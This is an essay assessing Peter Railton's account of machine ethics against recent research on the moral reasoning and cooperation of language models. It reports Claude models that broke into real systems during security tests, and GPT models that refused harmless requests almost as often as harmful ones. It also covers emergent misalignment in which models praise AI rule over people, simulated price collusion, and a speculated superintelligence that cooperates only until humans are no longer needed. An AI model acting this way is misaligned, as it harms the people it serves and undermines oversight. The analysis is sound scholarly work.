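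Railton's best reply is to trust intuitions by default. People have to begin by relying on them, and revise them when they conflict with experience, argument or each other. His account of the trolley cases also suggests that the intuition about Footbridge is partly a prediction about what sort of person pushes people off bridges. If so, people do get feedback on it, because everyone finds out sooner or later which of their acquaintances they can rely on.

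This is a good defence of intuition in everyday life, but it gives less support to the conclusion that pushing is wrong. Experience can confirm that people willing to push make bad roommates without showing that the five workers should die. In a 2017 reply that he calls a "friendly counterpoint", Greene says he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. Greene has long thought that intuitions are least reliable on problems people have little experience of. Railton could answer that his students have met plenty of ruthless people, even though they have never faced a runaway trolley, but that would not help with a problem that is new in every respect. A machine that had learned its ethics well in ordinary life would have the same limitation.

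### Whether language models notice what matters

In 2020 Railton asked whether general-purpose learning could find the ethical structure in human interaction, much as language systems had found grammar in text. Language models have since learned from an enormous record of people arguing about how to behave, so researchers can now test whether the models have found that structure.

A right answer to a standard dilemma proves little, however, because the model may be repeating material from its training data, which can include both the dilemma and commentary on it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing appropriate answers, while competence is producing them because of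 the morally relevant considerations, which is close to what Railton means by apt responsiveness. Haas's group recommends testing models on new cases that vary one detail at a time. For example, a model's verdict on a lie should depend on whether the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

The roadmap proposes tests but reports no results from them. It describes earlier work in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that he does not believe current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

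The philosopher Seth Lazar and his collaborators are more optimistic. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked models and people to list the relevant features of a case, link them to reasons and argue for a conclusion. The study used only twelve cases. Judges who did not know which answers came from models rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers added a lot of irrelevant detail to the cases, the models tended to do worse relative to people.

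In a much larger study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) from the same group re-examined that weakness. They gave eight models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list every morally relevant feature. They then repeated each case with a distraction: an emotional or neutral story before it, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated chat. A program turned each listed feature into a vector, a long row of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors for the original and repeated cases pointed in the same direction, with 1 being a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from completely unrelated cases. The distractions therefore changed the content of the lists fairly little, although they often changed the number of items.

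The researchers admit that a model could get a high score with stock phrases that fit any case. The gap between the two sets of scores partly addresses this worry, because stock phrases would match just as well across unrelated cases. A harder problem is that the test measures whether a list stays the same, not whether it is right, so a model that consistently overlooked the same thing would pass.

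The result also doesn't rule out bad verdicts. Other researchers had found that the same emotional stories could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are consistent if a model lists the same features each time but weighs them differently after a sad story, as people also do.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written detailed marking criteria. Leading models met about 68–72% of the criteria when they wrote a free analysis of a dilemma. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, for 100 dilemmas. An AI judge found that the three leading models' lists covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points. This comparison is fairer to the models, and it suggests that they know about considerations they don't always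 mention.

But four much smaller models covered 81.2–86.2%, and two of them beat one of the leading models, although their free analyses met only 53–58% of the criteria. If weak models can do nearly as well, listing considerations must be the easy part. The models differ far more in how well they combine considerations into a sound argument, and even the best left out more than a quarter of what the philosophers wanted. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks test different abilities, and think further training could close the gap.

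Lazar's 2026 overview, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment that comes closer to the pencil example. His group used real cases from internet forums to generate requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. Helping would harm nobody. The researchers gave models these requests and, for comparison, others that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tended to help with both. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling them apart. Children of three or four can see that a teacher's authority doesn't make a harmful rule right, so this is a striking failure in systems that can discuss the philosophy of authority at length. Lazar attributes this failure to the way developers train models to obey rules,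 not to a lack of ability.

Railton also separates understanding moral reasons from acting on them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

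The models seem to have failed partly because they didn't recognise the situation they were in, so we shouldn't conclude that they knew better and didn't care. A written test case identifies the situation for the model in advance. Railton's target includes both noticing and responding, and success on written cases is evidence for only some of the noticing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a higher standard than Railton's, on which moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. Railton doesn't require feelings, but he does require that a harm affect what the machine does.

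### Who chooses what a machine learns from

A prejudiced model could easily pass a test of consistency, so it matters where its moral sense came from. In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book that contains Railton's chapter, the philosopher John Symons argues that choosing what a machine learns from is already a moral decision. Somebody has to decide whether it should learn about sex from pornography, as many young people do, or about race from extremist forums, and describing how people behave will not settle that. Symons concludes that a machine that is learning ethics needs morally sensitive teachers who can criticise the norms of their own community.

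Symons also misreads Railton as holding that becoming a moral agent means "conforming to the judgments and practices of a moral community". In the chapter, Railton explicitly rejects machines that align themselves with the preferences or values of the people they meet, and one of his main examples is children who resist adults in authority. He told Perry that any decent ethics for AI must allow for correction and criticism, because people use morality to criticise their opinions.

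The objection still holds once the misreading is corrected. A child who defies a teacher relies on a sense of harm that the child had to acquire, and a child raised among people who treated some group's pain as unimportant might not defy an order to hurt a member of that group. Railton's own example of what people used to believe about gay people also shows how bad data can distort moral views. His remedy is broader experience, but a developer who broadens a machine's experience still has to decide what to include. Removing every racist text from the training data might even leave a model worse at recognising racism. Railton can fairly reply that parents face the same problem, and that choosing a child's surroundings leaves the child more room to disagree than dictating the child's conclusions would.

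Language models complicate this in a way neither Railton nor Symons fully anticipated. They were trained on a vast amount of bad moral reasoning along with the good, and Lazar thinks the best of them now probably reason about ethics better than the average person. He considers it an open question why they picked up the good reasoning. Presumably, part of the answer is that developers train them further after they have learned from text, rewarding some answers and discouraging others. This is far more explicit teaching than Railton thinks children need, and much of it relies on people's preferences, which he did not want machines to copy.

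## How driverless cars and fishing boats could learn to cooperate

Railton proposes that machines learn how to treat others while they learn everything else, instead of in a later round of training. In his 2020 chapter, he suggests that a machine could watch people and other machines for many hours and try to predict what will happen in the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute. The longer the span, the more the machine has to understand. Physics largely determines where a moving car will be an instant from now, but where it will be in a minute depends on where the driver wants to go.

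Machines could also compete with people at predicting social situations or telling credible stories about them, while a judge tries to work out which accounts came from a machine. They could work as apprentices or partners in shared tasks. Self-driving cars, for example, could learn to get through a crowded holiday parking lot or merge into rush-hour bridge traffic, where a driver must sometimes be forceful and sometimes give way. The machines would start out curious and trusting by default, as Railton thinks infants do.

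A machine that learns as an apprentice, rather than just by watching, has partners who can object to how it behaves or refuse to work with it again. Their reactions would give it some feedback on its moral mistakes, at least when the people it wrongs are present and able to complain.

### Cars at an intersection

In his University of Oxford interview with Devolder, Railton describes several cars, some with human drivers, that reach an intersection at the same time. Each aims to reach its destination quickly and without a collision. If they all go at once, none will get through, but they will all get through sooner if they can signal to one another or know what to expect from one another.

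Suppose a human driver makes a small movement that a driverless car interprets as pulling in. The car holds back and the driver squeezes through. This works once, but if people do it regularly, the cars will learn to block them in advance, and everyone will be stuck again. Railton concludes that people have an obligation to signal honestly to driverless cars, much like their obligation to be honest with each other.

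A driverless car can trust other drivers by default, but it would be easy to exploit if it never revised that trust. In his second Uehiro lecture, Railton said that drivers in California had learned to cut in front of Waymo's cars, which would stop and wait while traffic piled up behind them. The cars had to become more assertive. They also need to recognise a driver who speeds past a line of merging traffic and tries to push in at the front, and to close the gap as human drivers do.

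Railton thinks the cars also need some concern for how others fare. He imagines two cars at a Y-shaped junction where neither has priority. If each considers only its own advantage, he says, they could be stuck there for the rest of the day. This seems wrong, because a selfish car would rather go second than not go at all, and choosing at random who goes first would suit both. Traffic lights work well among selfish drivers for the same reason. Concern for others matters more where one agent can gain by exploiting another's restraint, as in fishing.

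### Two boats and a lake

Railton told Devolder that if automatic fishing boats valued only their own catch, they would overfish, as people do. They could learn to fish sustainably if they also gave some value to how the other boats did and got some benefit from coordinating. In the lecture, he said DeepMind researchers had found that agents that learned from rewards could sustain a shared resource as long as they gave at least some value to the other players' outcomes.

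A simple example shows how much value might be enough. The numbers are illustrative and not Railton's. Two boats earn 10 each if both hold back and 6 each if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 13 and the other earns 4. A selfish boat overfishes whatever the other does, because it earns 13 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if the other overfishes. Two selfish boats therefore earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by holding back.

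Now let each boat add *w* times the other's catch to its own score:

| This boat's choice | Score if the other holds back | Score if the other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 + 10*w* | 4 + 13*w* |
| Overfish | 13 + 4*w* | 6 + 6*w* |

If the other boat holds back, holding back is better when 10 + 10*w* is more than 13 + 4*w*, which requires *w* to exceed 0.5. If the other boat overfishes, holding back is better when 4 + 13*w* is more than 6 + 6*w*, which requires *w* to exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. A boat therefore always overfishes when *w* is below 2/7 and always holds back when it is above 0.5. Between those values, its best choice is the opposite of the other boat's, so one boat is likely to overfish while the other makes all the sacrifices. "Some" concern for others is therefore not always enough. In this example, restraint is always best only if a boat values the other's catch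 more than half as much as its own.

A boat with a high *w* is also easy to exploit, since it will hold back and earn 4 even if the other boat always overfishes. An owner who wants the biggest catch does best by setting *w* to zero, whatever the other owner does, so the owners face the same dilemma the boats had. Railton's solution works if somebody makes every owner adopt it, or if the owners also care about one another's catch.

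Boats usually meet more than once, which gives even selfish ones a reason to limit their catch. Suppose each boat limits its catch until the other overfishes, and from then on overfishes every season itself. A boat that overfishes first gets 13 once and 6 in every later season, instead of 10 in every season. If it values each season at *d* times the one before, it does better by limiting its catch when 10/(1 − *d*) is more than 13 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, when *d* is more than 3/7. A selfish boat that values future seasons enough can therefore fish sustainably. But it will stop limiting its catch once it expects to leave the lake, or once the other boat can no longer punish it.

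### Language models in a simulated fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language models in a similar situation in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch. They then see one another's catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The researchers tried to write instructions that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation.

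Most models failed to sustain the shared resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all twelve months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river. When the researchers added a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit, this fell to 33%. Agents that could not talk to one another overused the resource by 22% more.

The failures seem to have come largely from poor foresight. Models lasted longer if they were better at working out a sustainable catch from what they expected the others to do. The researchers also added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. This raised survival by four months on average, although the sentence contained no instruction to care about anybody. These results support Railton's view that intelligence helps agents cooperate,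 but give less support to his view that they must also value one another's catch.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs for each model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year every time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, overfished, and the fish stock collapsed in the first month. With the extra sentence, it lasted the year and caught the maximum possible amount.

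The researchers then mixed the models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek agents, it overfished in the first month, the others proposed a limit, and it complied. The lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, the lake survived in one run out of three. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month, before the DeepSeek agents could influence them. Railton hopes that a community of cooperative agents can lead others to cooperate, but in these runs it could do so only when the greedy agents were few enough for the lake to survive their first catch.

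Another test casts doubt on how well the models understood the problem. Curvo's group changed the story so that the agents shared a house and had to remove trash, but kept the mathematics the same. Most of the models that had ruined the fishery now cooperated for the full twelve months. Perhaps their training data included a great deal of text about sharing chores. An agent that responded to the ethically relevant features of the situation would have treated the two cases more alike.

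Later work has used both language models and simpler learners. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested a program that learned by trial and error in a version of the same fishery. It looked for the one action that would be best if every agent took it, which is close to Immanuel Kant's test of what would happen if everyone did the same. Each agent caught 120 tons over the year, the most that five agents can each catch without depleting the lake. This is better evidence that machines can learn to fish sustainably than the results from language models, which had already learned about overfishing from text. But the method assumes that everyone will act alike, so it wouldn't protect a boat from a neighbour that behaves differently.

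Language models also have trouble governing themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on laws for their fishery, including fines for excessive catches and the removal of members. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Giving them more time to reason or some starting savings helped somewhat.

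More experience does not always make agents more cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-boat example. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it could remember one round and 25% when it could remember eighty. Several other models cooperated almost every time, no matter how much they could remember. Railton expects experience to make default trust more selective, but GPT-OSS-20B seems to have lost most of its trust.

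### Allies under a social contract

Railton calls the machines he hopes for "allies". An ally is more than a tool, because it can decide whether to cooperate, but it doesn't have to be a person. He bases the idea on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that reasonable people would accept limits on their freedom if others did the same. Under the rules Hobbes listed, such people would seek peace where they could hope for it, claim only as much liberty as they would allow others, repay kindness, forgive those who repent, and let somebody else judge their disputes. Railton replaces "man" with "agent" throughout the rules and argues that they still make sense for anything engineers would call an agent.

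People already make agreements with companies and governments, although outsiders often can't find out how these bodies reach their decisions. Railton says that people have learned to live with them by building institutions and norms that restrain them, though this is "still a work in progress". Hobbes thought agreements were worth little without a ruler strong enough to enforce them. A company that breaks a contract can lose money in court, and its directors can sometimes go to prison. A court could also penalize a machine's owner, but nobody has yet worked out what it could take from the machine itself to make it keep an agreement.

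Machines could also keep agreements with one another that benefit those who take part but harm people who are left out, such as customers. In the same lecture, Railton imagined that all the Teslas in a busy parking lot secretly shared information and sent false signals, so that Tesla owners got more of the spaces. Something like this has happened in simulated markets, where learning programs have settled on high prices without anyone telling them to collude.

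Railton thinks a social contract would also give people duties to machines. He asked Devolder to imagine a trading program that makes some money for itself on the side, and someone who borrows from it, promises to repay and doesn't. Railton thinks this is unfair to the program even if no human loses anything, because the borrower cheated a program that had dealt honestly. The borrower has private experiences and the program may have none, but Railton doesn't see what that has to do with fairness.

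The philosopher Jeff McMahan and others in the Oxford audience objected that machines do not have interests in the relevant sense. According to Kiener, they argued that satisfying an interest makes its owner better off, and that an AI system has no well-being to improve. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones but still thought they were genuine, because events can help or hinder a system in achieving the goals set by its value function. In the interview he added that people also care about achieving many of their goals for reasons other than how it feels.

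This reply is not enough, because a thermostat also has a goal, and opening a window hinders it without wronging the thermostat. Railton could answer that the trading program is far more sophisticated and relied on a promise. Those differences would explain why people should take its reactions into account, since a program that lost money would presumably stop lending, but not why the loss is bad *for the program*. On his own view, value depends on what matters to a creature, so he would have to show that a goal in a program can matter to it in that way.

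Kiener makes the same point about benefits and raises two further problems. First, trust differs from reliance. A friend who promises to help you move house and doesn't come betrays you, but a computer that breaks down while you are writing only disappoints you. People usually reserve trust for full moral agents, which Railton says machines are not. Second, parties to a contract can hold each other to account, and Railton agrees that machines cannot yet do this in any morally relevant sense. Kiener concludes that the social contract may be useful but means something more limited when it includes machines.

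Kiener's conclusion seems right. The contract works well as a guide to design, because a car can send reliable signals and respond to people's signals without having any well-being. People also have good reasons to be honest with driverless cars, because the cars carry passengers and share the road with other drivers, but those reasons don't show that anyone owes honesty to the car itself.

Railton accepts that Hobbes's rules apply among agents that are roughly equal in power, and the agents in the simulated fishery are exactly equal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that they all have the same role and the same right to fish, and proposes a version in which one agent is allowed to take all the remaining fish. That agent would have much less to gain from a contract.

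### Can ethics be separated from intelligence?

Railton's boldest claim is that a powerful machine might be safe even without equals to restrain it, if ethical responsiveness were part of intelligence itself. In the chapter, he suggests that noticing evidence and noticing ethically relevant features may have a common root. If so, it would be hard to remove a machine's ethical sense without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

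Railton cites the link between psychopathy and poor planning as part of his evidence. He argues that even successful "Machiavellian" people depend on communities they could not have built. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. People with strongly Machiavellian traits are more likely to follow simple economic theory and look after only their own winnings. Railton says that no known society mostly plays this way, and that the communities that cooperate best depart furthest from it. He also reports that in a prisoner's dilemma, people find successful cooperation more rewarding than exploiting a partner, although exploitation pays more.

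Cooperation has made humanity more capable. According to Railton, a two-year-old child solves problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age, but children can also join in shared tasks and learn from earlier generations. However, this is evidence about communities. A group of cheats would learn less than a group of honest people, but one cheat in an honest group can learn everything the others know. Even if psychopathy and poor planning often occur together, a single cause may produce both. In that case, removing someone's concern for others would not make them worse at planning.

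Recent experiments on language models count against the claim more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on a narrow programming task could make it behave badly in general. The trained model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI ruling over people, to about 20% of selected questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reported small models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. A model could stay coherent while getting worse at difficult problems, but one that had lost a core part of its intelligence would probably show more obvious damage.

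Models can also be highly capable before they receive any safety training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after further training on human feedback, which included training to refuse harmful requests. The model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before this training and 74.0% after. Such exams don't test the ability to work with others, which is the kind of intelligence Railton has most in mind.

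Evidence on cooperation itself is no more encouraging. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies had become similar in how well they competed but still differed in how much they cooperated. If intelligence led to cooperation, the strongest models should have become more alike in both. The result for the strongest models is tentative because the researchers tested each one only once in each condition.

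Railton could fairly reply that developers add much of a language model's good behaviour after it has learned most of what it knows, which is the arrangement he warned would make ethics easy to remove. The experiments don't show what would happen to a machine that had learned to cooperate from the beginning. But nobody has built and tested such a machine, so his claim remains a hypothesis.

Part of the claim may still hold, because a misaligned model presumably retains knowledge of what harm is and what people find offensive. It would be hard to remove that without also removing much of the model's knowledge of people. But apt responsiveness also requires the right response, which appears to be much easier to change than the knowledge.

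### Would a superintelligence want partners?

Railton hopes that machines far more intelligent than people would choose to work with them. He admits that this is speculation, but thinks people are more valuable "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder". He also thinks a superintelligent machine should be able to see this, especially if it grew up among people. In the lecture he said he had never understood why such a machine would want to dominate others when it could achieve more by being reasonable.

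A selfish boat limits its catch only while it expects to need the lake and the other boat can retaliate against overfishing. A very capable machine might cooperate with people for years for similar reasons, then stop when it no longer needed their help. Until then, its good behaviour would look the same as real concern. People trade with those who have something to offer, but they have often taken what they wanted from those too weak to resist.

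Following Jean-Jacques Rousseau, Railton argues that a machine that wanted to dominate would unite people and the other machines against it as a common enemy, since none of them could pursue their own goals under its control. He told Devolder that protection against dictators comes from an alert population that can organise, and that machines might notice a dangerous rival before people did. His argument is plausible if the other machines are numerous, independent and strong enough. But they might find it safer to join the strongest machine than to oppose it.

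He also draws on the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician, to argue that a diverse community would make better decisions than a single ruler. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among three people will be right about 65% of the time, and one among 101 people about 98%. But this works only if the voters make mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so together they would be little more accurate than one copy. Condorcet's theorem also doesn't show that the community would make better decisions than a machine that was right 99% of the time. And a machine that valued other opinions could ask for them without sharing power.
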